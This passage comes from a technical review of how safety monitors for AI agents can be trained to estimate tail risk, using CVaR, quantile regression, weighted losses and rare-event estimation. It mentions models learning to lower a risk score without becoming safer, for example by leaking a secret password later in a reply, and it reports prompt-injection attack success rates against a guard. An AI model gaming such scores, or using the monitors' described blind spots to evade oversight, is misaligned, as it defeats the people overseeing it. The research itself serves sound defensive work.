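Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real data. They took user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues saw more forecasts that were too high, and Schwarzer and Niekum can partly explain why. The usual way of plotting the ten highest scores makes the line too steep on average, which raises the forecast. An operator therefore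 can't assume that the method is cautious just because it has overestimated risks on other prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum address the problem by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large mock deployment, measure the forecast's error, and fine-tune the model to reduce it. Training could also reduce the error by making the model riskier, so they block the training signal from any score that the update would raise. In a run without this safeguard, the forecast improved, but the model's highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5.

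In the password game, where attackers try to make the model reveal a password, fine-tuning with the safeguard reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while training the model directly to leak less reduced it less than 6-fold. In a small navigation game with traps, the new method reduced the error 14-fold, but ordinary training for a higher score reduced it just as much. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error about 3-fold. Earlier attempts on those prompts had ruined the model's replies.

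This remedy needs the rare failures in its training data. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the fine-tuned models on new prompts, but only of the kinds covered in training. A model may also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models, and the fine-tuned model leaked the password in none of its replies.

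Neither team used these forecasts to label prefixes, and the method isn't suited to it because it estimates how risky the worst prompt will be without identifying that prompt. The forecasts could help a developer decide how many prompts to collect before the training set is likely to contain a very dangerous one. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest p seen so far during deployment and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk.

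### Spending rollouts where the tail is uncertain

If a run passes through many states, complete rollouts spend most of their samples on steps where little can go wrong. An agent may read twenty web pages before it opens the police form, and each rollout from the beginning repeats all that reading. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, instead restart the process at chosen states, and sample most from the states that matter most for CVaR:

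1. Sample the next step a few times from every state. This is the pilot.
2. Build a model of whole runs from these samples, and calculate how much CVaR for the whole process would change with each sampled step. Call the spread of these effects σ for that state.
3. Divide most of the remaining samples between the states in proportion to σ, and give every state a small minimum share.
4. Calculate CVaR from the new samples.

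The rule in step 3 comes from the size of the sampling error. With n samples from a state, that state adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error of the CVaR estimate. Suppose one state has a σ of 3, another has a σ of 1, and 400 samples remain. An equal split gives an expected squared error of 9/200 + 1/200 = 0.05, while a 300 to 100 split gives 9/300 + 1/100 = 0.04. The gain is larger when the uncertainty is concentrated in fewer states. If only one of ten equally visited states matters, the ideal allocation has a tenth of the expected squared error of an equal split.

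Bourigault and colleagues tested Tail-Influence Sampling on CliffWalking, a standard grid game in which a wrong step brings a large penalty. Its squared error was 76% lower than that of complete rollouts with the same number of steps, and 41% lower than when they allocated samples by how often the process visits each state. They also ran tests on chains of language model calls that review answers to financial questions. With six calls per run and Phi-4-mini as the model, a modified version of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of up to 3.4 compared with complete rollouts.

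However, the pilot can miss a rare catastrophe, just as rollouts can. If a state's few pilot samples are all harmless, the method gives it few further samples. On multiple-choice questions with six calls per run, this made the original method worse than an equal split for two of six language models. The modified version averages the tail-based shares with shares based on visits, and its error was less than a tenth of an equal split's for all six models. It still offers little protection when a dangerous state is rarely visited and its pilot samples are all harmless.

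Bourigault and colleagues also prove that targeting the tail sometimes brings no benefit. If the share of runs that do any harm is below α, the worst share α contains all the harmful runs and some harmless ones, so CVaR equals the mean harm divided by α. The samples that best estimate the mean then also best estimate CVaR. As training targets, CVaR and the mean likewise give the same ranking among prefixes where the probability of any harm is below α.

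Researchers have only used the method to evaluate fixed agents and workflows. Its model of whole runs contains an outcome distribution for every state, which a developer could turn into labels. But the method depends on seeing the same states repeatedly. The experiments with language models had fewer than 100 states to sample from, and each state described little more than the latest answer and the model's confidence. A web agent's full transcript almost never repeats, so a developer would first have to group transcript prefixes into a small number of states, with the same risk of grouping a dangerous prefix with safe ones.

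### Estimating risk from inside the network

The Alignment Research Center has a more ambitious proposal that doesn't require finding a failure. It wants to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal structure, treating the AI system and a catastrophe detector as one long network. The method starts with a distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of activations in each layer from the one before, ending with the detector's output. In the simplest version, every approximation is a multivariate normal distribution.

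In the center's example, the detector flags an action only if 20 features are all unusually strong at once. If each feature is independently strong for one input in 100, the probability of a flag is (1/100)^20 = 10^−40, and no feasible amount of sampling would be likely to find such an input. This estimate depends on independence. If a single cause makes all 20 features strong together, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. When the center published the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

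*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on small language models by estimating how often a random input makes a particular rare token the model's most likely output. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produce the token, did best. Extrapolating from activations also beat ordinary sampling. One extrapolation method splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 activations yield a million combinations.

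That ranking depends on how the researchers score the errors. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same setting without this adjustment, for probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The input searches often found no example of the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of 0. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

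Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare token in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth of the activations pass each of seven stages, the estimate is 10^−7. This method was less biased than recombination, though its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer labelling prefixes for catastrophes might also prefer recombination, even though it would lead to more false alarms.

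Later work from the Alignment Research Center estimates a network's expected output more efficiently than ordinary sampling, without running the network on any input, but only for simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers wide, untrained networks with random weights. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method can also estimate low probabilities in these networks.

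All of this work evaluates networks over a distribution of inputs, and none of it labels prefixes for a monitor. A method for labeling prefixes would have to start from one fixed prefix and account for the random choice of every later token, along with whatever websites and tools send back. Even tiny trained networks are already difficult for these methods. *AlgZoo*, which presents the Alignment Research Center's collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, says that even matching random sampling on most of the larger ones would be a major breakthrough. One of these larger models has 432 parameters, while the smallest model that generated StreamGuard's rollouts has about 7 billion.

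## How do risk-sensitive losses change what a monitor learns?

Once the training data include a rare catastrophe, the loss determines how much that catastrophe changes the monitor's score. Losses called "risk-sensitive" differ in what they give extra weight to: the worst completions of a prefix, the training examples that the monitor predicts worst, or the most suspicious positions in a run. Only the first kind reliably makes the score a measure of the tail rather than an average.

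### Weighting completions, examples or positions

For prefix B, where 1% of completions cause a harm of 100 and the rest cause none, a monitor trained with squared error on all completions learns the mean, 1. If the developer trains it on only the worst 5% of completions, the monitor learns their mean, CVaR(0.05), which is 20.

CVaR can also be used to weight training examples by their loss. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which is about classifiers that fail on small groups in their data, describes an objective that averages the loss over the fraction α of training points with the highest loss. *PERO* (2026) describes the same objective for classifiers of encrypted network traffic. This objective emphasizes the examples with the worst predictions, which are not necessarily those with the most harmful outcomes.

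If the extra weight depends only on the prefix, the target stays the same. Multiplying the loss of every completion of prefix B by five makes the average loss five times as large, but a prediction of 1 still minimizes it. The weight matters only when the monitor has to trade accuracy on one prefix against accuracy on another.

Selecting individual examples by their loss does change what the monitor learns. Suppose every training run shares one prefix, so the monitor must give them all the same score, and the loss is the average squared error over the worst-predicted 5% of runs. For prefix B, that 5% includes all the catastrophes, and the best score is 20, the same as CVaR. But if the prefix leads to a harm of 100 in 99% of completions and no harm in the other 1%, the harmless completions have the largest errors, and the best score is 80. That is below both the mean of 99 and the CVaR(0.05)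 of 100, so this "risk-sensitive" loss makes a near-certain catastrophe look less dangerous than it is.

In the regression example in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), selecting single examples with a high loss leads to overestimates because it favors noisy data. The paper's method avoids this by selecting inputs with a high average loss.

A risk-sensitive loss may also offer little gain. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows that in classification, ordinary training on the average loss already achieves the lowest CVaR loss. If every prediction is either right or wrong, an error rate of e gives a CVaR loss of min(1, e/α), so the lowest error rate also gives the lowest CVaR.

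Weights on positions work similarly. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) gives the highest weights to safety-critical words in aviation messages, such as altitudes and runways. Fixed weights like these don't change the best prediction at any position. The weights in Cunningham and colleagues' probe loss instead depend on the probe's scores elsewhere in the run. This loss lowers the scores of ambiguous openings, but it doesn't make a severe ending count for more than a mild one.

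### Finding CVaR by minimizing

To weight the worst completions, a developer has to know which ones they are. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 finds the cutoff and the average beyond it together:

CVaR(α) = min over c of c + E[max(H − c, 0)] / α

Raising the cutoff c by a small amount raises the first term by that amount and lowers the second by P(H > c)/α times as much. The two changes cancel when a share α of completions has H above c, so the best c is the quantile Q(1 − α).

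For prefix B and α = 0.05, any c between 0 and 100 gives

c + 0.01 × (100 − c) / 0.05 = 20 + 0.8c,

which is smallest at c = 0, where it equals 20. A negative c gives 20 − 19c, which is larger. If α is 0.005, the expression becomes 200 − c, which falls until c reaches 100, so CVaR(0.005) is 100.

The formula also provides a way to train on single outcomes. If the developer knows the right c for a prefix, they can replace each outcome score H with

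R = c + max(H − c, 0) / α

and train with squared error. For prefix B, R is 0 in 99% of completions and 2,000 in 1%, so its mean is 20. This avoids the bias that comes from calculating CVaR separately for each prefix from 16 rollouts. If c is wrong, the result is too high, never too low. A cutoff of 10 for prefix B gives 28.

*Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) does something similar in a communications system. It estimates one cutoff from a batch of complete runs and trains a predictor on how far each run exceeds it. The predictor helps train the system's controller, so it isn't a monitor. A monitor trained this way would use the same cutoff for every prefix, so it wouldn't learn each prefix's own CVaR. It would learn the average amount by which harm exceeds the cutoff, with any harm up to the cutoff counted as 0.

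Training on CVaR can also be unstable when tail data are scarce. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) constructs a case in which this happens.

### Why CVaR needs a second output

A monitor trained with the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression as its loss and c as its output learns the quantile, because the quantile is the c that minimizes the expression. CVaR is the expression's value at that minimum. For prefix B, this monitor would output 0.

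Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, call a property of a distribution elicitable if some loss, averaged over outcomes, is minimized only by the correct value of that property. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and quantiles are elicitable through a different loss. CVaR is not elicitable, so replacing the loss with another one does not solve the problem.

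*Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a condition that explains this. If an elicitable property has the same value for two distributions, it must also have that value for any mixture of them, because a score that minimizes the average loss for each distribution also minimizes it for the mixture.

CVaR breaks this rule. Prefix B has a CVaR(0.05) of 20, and so does a prefix that always leads to a harm of 20. If a monitor sees the two equally often and can't tell them apart, 0.5% of the completions have a harm of 100 and 50% have a harm of 20. The worst 5% consist of that 0.5% and another 4.5% at 20, so their average harm is (0.5 × 100 + 4.5 × 20) / 5 = 28. A loss for CVaR would have to be smallest at a prediction of 20 for each prefix alone but at 28 for the two together, which is impossible.

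Fissler and Ziegel proved that CVaR and the matching quantile are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. A monitor can therefore learn CVaR if it has two outputs, c for the quantile and e for CVaR. The family of losses that Fissler and colleagues write out includes this simple one:

L = (K − e) · R + e²/2

Here R is the same expression as before, K is a constant above the top of the severity scale, and e stays below K. For any c, the average loss is smallest when e is the mean of R. Because K − e is positive, minimizing the loss also moves c towards the value that minimizes the mean of R. That value is the quantile, and the mean of R is then CVaR. For prefix B with K = 200, the average loss is 3,800 when the outputs are c = 0 and e = 20, compared with 3,980.5 when the monitor reports the ordinary mean, e = 1.

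Dimitriadis and Bayer (2017), in *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework*, fit two-output models of this kind. In their simulations, accuracy and computing time depended strongly on which loss they chose from the family. The best losses rank forecasts the same way in any unit of measurement. One such loss is log e + R/e, but it has no minimum for a prefix that never leads to harm, because it keeps falling as e approaches 0. The paper's statistical guarantees also assume that outcomes are spread smoothly around the quantile, whereas most harm scores are exactly 0.

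A developer who wants only one output still has some options. If harm is binary, an ordinary monitor can learn the probability of harm, p, and the developer can calculate CVaR as min(1, p/α). If harm is graded, the developer can calculate CVaR from many rollouts per prefix and train the monitor on the result. The impossibility result doesn't apply here because each label is already a tail average. But for the two prefixes that look alike, the monitor would learn the average of their CVaRs, 20, rather than 28.

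Monitors that predict CVaR are also harder to compare. Dimitriadis and Bayer point out that no loss can consistently rank competing forecasts of CVaR alone. A developer with two monitors that output only CVaR therefore can't tell which is better by comparing their average loss on held-out runs, as they could if the monitors predicted the mean.

### Exponential risk

Another risk measure works with a single output. The entropic risk of a prefix is

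(1/β) log E[exp(βH)],

where β controls how strongly severe outcomes count. For prefix B with β = 0.1, the expectation is 0.99 + 0.01 × e^10, or about 221, and the entropic risk is 10 × log 221, or about 54. For prefix A, which always leads to a harm of 1, it is 1 at every β.

| β | Entropic risk of prefix B |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 54 |
| 1 | 95 |

As β approaches 0, the entropic risk approaches the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

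Entropic risk is elicitable, meaning that it is the output that minimizes the average value of some loss. If H is the harm and v is the monitor's output, one such loss is exp(β(H − v)) − β(H − v) − 1. With β = 0.1, this loss is about 142 when the monitor underestimates the harm by 50, but only about 4 when it overestimates the harm by 50.

The logarithm doesn't change the order of the scores, so entropic risk ranks prefixes exactly as the mean of exp(βH) does. It is therefore an expected-value target on a severity scale that gives large harms extra weight. A developer could get the same ranking by converting the safety judge's scores to exp(βH) and training an ordinary monitor on them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) credits Howard and Matheson (1972) with a general version of this transformation for sequential decisions.

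Choosing β is difficult. At β = 0.1, a 0.1% chance of a harm of 100 has a mean of only 0.1 but scores 31, more than a guaranteed harm of 30. The right β also depends on the units. If every harm doubles and β stays at 0.1, prefix B's score rises from 54 to 154. Entropic risk is therefore not coherent in the sense of Artzner and colleagues, which requires the score to double too.

### Charging more for a miss

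The simplest risk-sensitive loss makes missing a harmful run more expensive than raising a false alarm. For binary harm, the developer multiplies the cross-entropy of harmful examples by a weight w. If a share p of completions is harmful, the average loss is

−wp log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v),

which is smallest at v = wp / (wp + 1 − p). With w = 99, the best scores are:

| True risk p | Best score v |
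|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.99 |

The score rises whenever p does, so the weight doesn't change the ranking. The score exceeds 0.5 when wp is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is above 1/(1 + w). With w = 99, a threshold of 0.5 on this monitor therefore produces the same alarms as a threshold of 0.01 on an unweighted one, provided both have learned their best scores.

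The same threshold follows directly from the costs of the two errors. An alarm is worthwhile when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule to security alerts, setting the threshold at C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. The rule requires calibrated scores, so harm must occur in 1% of the cases that score 0.01. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that if the costs change, a calibrated classifier only needs a new threshold, while a classifier tuned for one cost ratio may be very unreliable at others.

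Real monitors learn imperfectly, so weighting might still help or hurt. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this on chest X-rays and photographs in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained some models with a 99-to-1 weight on one class, such as pneumonia, and others without weights. They then converted the unweighted models' probabilities with the formula above and scored both sets of models with the weighted loss. On average, the unweighted models had a lower loss in every task, including 7% lower for pneumonia and 27% lower for recognizing cats, even though the weighted models had been trained on that loss.

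Autor and colleagues explain that with a large weight, the best score is close to 1 at most levels of risk, so learning to distinguish a 30% risk from a 60% one barely reduces the loss. At very small risks, weighting instead increases the benefit of learning such differences. Weighting might therefore suit rare catastrophes, although it made the results worse for pneumonia, which appeared in only 0.3% of the training data.

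Weighting failures by severity does more than move the monitor's threshold. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained early warning monitors to predict whether anything would go wrong for a simulated robot in about the next five seconds. The labels are binary, but a failure with cost c gets the weight 1 + 2c. The costs are 1 for straying from the path, 5 for a near-miss and 25 for a collision, so the weights are 3, 11 and 51.

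Suppose one prefix has a 10% chance of the robot straying, and another has a 2% chance of a collision. An unweighted monitor scores them 0.1 and 0.02. If the loss weights straying by 3 and collisions by 51, the optimal odds, v/(1 − v), are 0.1 × 3 / 0.9 for the first prefix and 0.02 × 51 / 0.98 for the second. These correspond to scores of 0.25 and 0.51, so the prefix with the collision risk now ranks higher. The monitor still learns an average, but one that accounts for severity, and the developer doesn't have to change the labels or the model.

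Ferzana's results for the simplest model, logistic regression, show how much of the improvement may come from extra alarms:

| Training | Near-misses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Classes balanced, severity ignored | 85.1% | 14.3% |
| Standard training, threshold moved | 91.8% | 23.7% |
| Fixed severity weights | 98.5% | 33.3% |
| Weights that also depend on speed, distance and sensor noise | 99.8% | 49.9% |

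These rates count short windows of a run, not whole runs. When Ferzana set the thresholds to give both weighted versions a false-alarm rate of about 33%, the two versions caught 98.4% and 98.6% of near-misses. The more elaborate weights had mostly made the monitor raise alarms more readily. Ferzana didn't include the unweighted version in this comparison, so it is still unclear whether fixed severity weights improve the ranking of dangerous cases.

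The first simulation produced no collisions. In a second simulation, 108 of 600 runs ended in a collision. There, fixed weights raised the share of collision warnings caught from 85.0% to 96.6%, but false alarms also rose from 23.5% to 41.3%.

### A guard that checks the worst 5%

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAS, a guard that applies a tail measure to language model agents without training a monitor. Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs for the action the agent has chosen. A set of rules and a language model, GPT-5-mini, give each output a cost. TAS then takes a weighted average of the worst 5% of these costs and compares it with what remains of a budget of 20 for the whole run.

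If the tail cost exceeds the remaining budget, the guard rejects the action and makes the agent choose another. After several failed attempts, it ends the run with a safe reply. If the tail cost is within the budget, the action goes ahead and its cost is subtracted from the budget, so early risks leave less room for later ones.

The costs are graded, unlike the labels of most monitors. Under the rules alone, a read-only action in the lowest risk class has a cost of 0.4. An irreversible action in the highest class that targets an outside address has a cost of at least 47.5, more than twice the budget.

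Pan and colleagues compared TAS with eleven other defenses on three benchmarks. On Agent Security Bench, attackers put malicious instructions either in the user's prompt (direct attacks) or in material the agent reads (indirect attacks). These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, averaged over Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2:

| Defense | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
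| None | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Best competing defense | 63.9% | 46.0% |
| TAS with the mean instead of the tail | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% |

Without attacks, the agents completed 63.6% of tasks with TAS and 61.8% with no defense. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, TAS reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%. An agent with TAS needed 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended one.

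Replacing the tail cost with the mean appears to remove almost all the protection. But Pan and colleagues don't describe lowering the budget to suit the mean, which is never higher than the tail cost and usually much lower. Suppose 10 of the 200 sampled outputs cost 25 and the rest cost 1. The tail cost is 25, so TAS rejects the action, but the mean is only 2.2, far below the budget of 20. With a budget of 2, the mean would also lead to rejection, but so would the means of some actions that always cost slightly more than 2. As with the StreamGuard labels, the tail and the mean need to be compared at equal rates of unnecessary rejection.

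The largest weight within the worst 5% is only 5% above the smallest, so the score is nearly the same as CVaR(0.05). Yet removing the weights raised the success rate of direct attacks from 45.2% to 62.5%. Such a large change is hard to explain by the weights alone, so the unweighted version probably differed in some other way as well.

The scoring model's prompt also has an optional field for the attacker's goal. If the tests filled it in, the results would be too favorable, because a guard in real use wouldn't know the goal. TAS samples only the next output, not the rest of the run, so it can miss a harmless-looking step that makes a later catastrophe likely.

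### Agents trained on the tail

Most recent work that trains on CVaR changes the agent instead of building a monitor for it. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) both use CVaR to train language models to avoid their worst replies. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the model's whole distribution of harm scores relative to a reference model, not just the average. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* notes that plain sampling would waste most samples, because training would use only the worst share α. Its method samples bad replies more often to train the model against them.

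Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, choose rules for when a human should review an agent's work, without training the agent or a monitor. They allow an optional limit on CVaR for tasks where the severity of failures matters.

Work on simulated robots is closer to monitoring because training often uses a critic, a network that predicts future cost from the current situation. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) and *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025), the critic learns quantiles of future cost, from which the method calculates CVaR. *BCPPO* (2026) compares its method with several tail-based ones. All three use the critic's predictions to improve the agent's behavior, not to raise alarms.

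*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) has the most detailed results. In one navigation task with a cost budget of 25 per run, a standard method had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stronger kinds of constraint, including one that uses a critic to predict 32 quantiles and average the highest ones. In navigation, the robots largely stopped doing their task before the tail came within budget.

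In the two running tasks with the worst tails, the quantile critic brought the tail within budget while the robots kept performing well. But methods that constrain average cost did the same once Tetteh and Fleming gave them a lower budget.

A developer could turn such a critic into a monitor by comparing its predicted CVaR with a threshold during a run. They would have to train it further on the finished agent, since the critic learned from an agent whose behavior was still changing.

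## What does a monitor gain from predicting quantiles?

A quantile is easier for a monitor to learn from single outcomes than CVaR, because it needs only one output and a simple loss, while CVaR needs two outputs and an unusual loss. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced this method, called quantile regression, in 1978. But the developer has to choose the level τ before training, and when a catastrophe is rare, a small change in τ can move the score from one end of the scale to the other.

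### A loss with two slopes

The pinball loss, which trains a monitor to predict the quantile Q(τ), charges different prices for guessing too low and too high. For an output v and an outcome H, the loss is

- τ × (H − v) if H is above v,
- (1 − τ) × (v − H) if H is at or below v.

At τ = 0.95, the loss for an underestimate is 19 times the loss for an overestimate of the same size. At τ = 0.5 the two losses are equal, and the best output is the median.

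The ten rollouts from the half-filled police form scored 0 six times, 0.1 twice, 0.2 once and 0.9 once. With τ set to 0.85, raising the monitor's output from 0.15 to 0.16 lowers the loss by 0.0085 on each of the two higher outcomes and raises it by 0.0015 on each of the eight lower ones, so the total loss falls by 0.005. Raising the output from 0.25 to 0.26 increases the total loss by 0.005, because only one outcome is higher and nine are lower. The total loss is smallest at an output of 0.2, which is Q(0.85).

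In general, let F(v) be the share of completions that score at most v. *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) gives the slope of the expected loss:

(1 − τ) F(v) − τ (1 − F(v)) = F(v) − τ

The loss keeps falling as v rises until F(v) reaches τ, which happens at Q(τ), and after that it rises.

As with the mean, a developer can train on each recorded run's single outcome score instead of on rollouts, and a monitor that can't tell some prefixes apart learns the quantile of their pooled outcomes. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) uses a similar setup to predict prices. It replaces a language model's usual output layer with one that predicts several quantiles, then trains on one observed price per text.

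### Prefix B at two levels

Prefix B leads to a harm of 100 in 1% of completions and to no harm in the rest. If the monitor outputs 0 at τ = 0.95, it underestimates 1% of outcomes by 100, for an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 = 0.95. If it outputs 100, it overestimates the other 99%, for a loss of 0.99 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.95.

| Output for prefix B | Expected loss at τ = 0.95 | Expected loss at τ = 0.995 |
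|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 2.95 | 0.745 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 0.495 |

The monitor therefore learns to output 0 at the lower quantile level and 100 at the higher one. The loss is linear between 0 and 100, so no output between them has a lower loss than both. The best output switches from 0 to 100 at τ = 0.99, which is 1 minus the probability of the catastrophe.

This means the developer has to pick τ before knowing how rare the catastrophe is. At τ = 0.995, a prefix with a 0.4% risk of catastrophe scores 0. At τ = 0.9999, it scores 100, but so does every other prefix with a risk above 0.01%, whether that risk is 0.02% or 50%. Changing the alarm threshold later doesn't help, because every threshold between 0 and 100 produces the same alarms. A monitor that predicts the mean would give those two risks scores of 0.02 and 50, and the operator could set the threshold anywhere between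 them.

The quantile is also hard to learn near the switch. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, prove bounds on how far a model with nearly the lowest possible loss can be from the true quantile, under mild assumptions about the data. For prefix B, the loss must be very close to the lowest possible to ensure that the output is near the true quantile. At τ = 0.9901, an output of 0 has a loss of 0.9901 and an output of 100 has a loss of 0.9801, so a monitor can be within about 1% of the lowest loss and still miss the catastrophe completely.

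With binary labels, switching an ordinary monitor to the pinball loss would turn its graded risk score into a yes-or-no answer for every prefix.

### When severity is hard to measure

Quantiles are more useful when harm comes in many degrees. They depend much more on the order of the outcomes than on their exact size. If a judge mistakenly gives one harmless run in 1,000 a score of 10,000, the mean rises by 10, while Q(0.95) usually hardly changes. A quantile is also finite when harms are so fat-tailed that their mean is infinite.

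A quantile also depends little on the severity scale. If a developer replaces every outcome score with its square root, each quantile becomes its own square root and the prefixes stay in the same order. Their order by mean can change. Prefix A, which always leads to a harm of 1, has the same mean as B on the original scale, but on the square-root scale A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0.1. Developers who disagree about whether a leaked customer record is ten or a thousand times as bad as a spam tip can still train the same quantile monitor, as long as they agree that the leak is worse. This partly answers Nagaraj and Lee's objection that different kinds of harm have no defensible exchange rate, although somebody still has to rank the harms.

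The score is also easy to interpret and to check. An output of 20 at τ = 0.95 means that at most 5% of completions should have a harm score above 20. If 12% of outcomes on held-out runs exceed their predictions, the predictions are too low, and conformal methods can use a calibration set to correct them. The pinball loss can also rank two monitors on held-out runs, but no loss can do this for monitors that predict CVaR alone.

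But even at a high level, a quantile doesn't depend on how large the harms above it are. At τ = 0.995, prefix B scores 100. A prefix that leads to a harm of 100 in 0.6% of completions and 10,000 in another 0.4% also scores 100, although its mean harm is 40.6 and prefix B's is 1. Dimitriadis and Bayer consider this the main drawback of value-at-risk, apart from its lack of coherence. They note that the Basel Accords, the international rules for banks, have been shifting from value-at-risk to CVaR.

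### Several levels at once

A monitor can predict quantiles at several levels instead of relying on one. At levels of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the correct outputs for prefix B are 0, 0 and 100, so the catastrophe has a probability between 0.1% and 1%. With enough levels, the average of the highest quantiles approximates CVaR. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* uses the more general spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of all the quantiles. An operator could choose these weights after training the monitor.

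Separately learned quantiles can contradict each other, however, a problem called quantile crossing. Suppose a monitor outputs 30 for Q(0.9) and 20 for Q(0.95). According to Q(0.95), at least 95% of completions score 20 or less, but according to Q(0.9), fewer than 90% do. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) points out that crossing implies negative probabilities and calls it a "fundamental validity failure".

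The simplest way to fix crossing quantiles is to sort the outputs. *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks* (2022) describes this method and proposes another, which penalizes crossing during training. Other networks are designed so that crossing cannot occur. *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024) describes a network that takes the quantile level τ as an input and whose output never falls as τ rises. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for robot control that predicts a median and a series of positive gaps, then adds gaps above the median and subtracts them below it to get 21 ordered quantiles.

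Requiring each predicted quantile to be at least as large as the ones below it makes the predictions consistent but not necessarily accurate. A monitor trained on too few catastrophes may predict 0 at every quantile level, which meets this requirement even if the true upper quantiles are higher.

### Levels beyond the data

Among n outcomes, about n(1 − τ) should lie above the τ-quantile. With 1,000 outcomes, that is 50 at τ = 0.95 but only one at τ = 0.999. *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (Pasche and Engelke, 2022) shows that ordinary estimates are badly biased at levels higher than that, because they can't exceed the largest outcome in the data. Chance can also cause large errors at lower levels. Among 200 outcomes from prefixes like B, there is a 40% chance of at most one catastrophe, in which case the monitor could learn 0 at τ = 0.995, where the right answer is 100.

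Extreme quantile regression extrapolates from less extreme outcomes. Pasche and Engelke's version has three steps:

1. Use ordinary quantile regression to predict a moderate quantile Q(τ₀), for example at τ₀ = 0.9.
2. Take the outcomes above it and train a network to predict how they spread out. It has two outputs, a scale σ and a shape ξ, which describe a generalized Pareto distribution. Extreme value theory predicts this form for the tails of many distributions.
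3. Calculate the extreme quantile from

Q(τ) = Q(τ₀) + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1].

Suppose Q(0.9) is 10, σ is 5 and ξ is 0.5. For τ = 0.999, the ratio in the formula is 0.1/0.001 = 100, and its square root is 10. So Q(0.999) is 10 + 10 × 9 = 100. If the network estimates ξ at 0.25 instead, Q(0.999) is only about 53. The shape ξ is hard to estimate because only the outcomes above the moderate quantile contribute to the estimate. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that using fewer outcomes makes the estimate noisier, while using more brings in outcomes that may not follow the tail's pattern.

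Pasche and Engelke tested the method on flood warning. They trained it on river data from 1930 to 1958 and applied it to the flood that hit Bern in August 2005. The day before the river first passed its 100-year level, the model forecast about a 2.5% chance that it would do so the next day, which is 920 times the usual daily probability of 1 in 36,500.

Moderate floods contain information about extreme ones because river levels vary continuously, but the harm from an agent often doesn't vary that way. Prefix B has no completions with harm between 0 and 100, so it provides no moderate cases to extrapolate from. The method seems better suited to harms that vary in amount, such as money lost or records leaked.

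### Quantile models for language models

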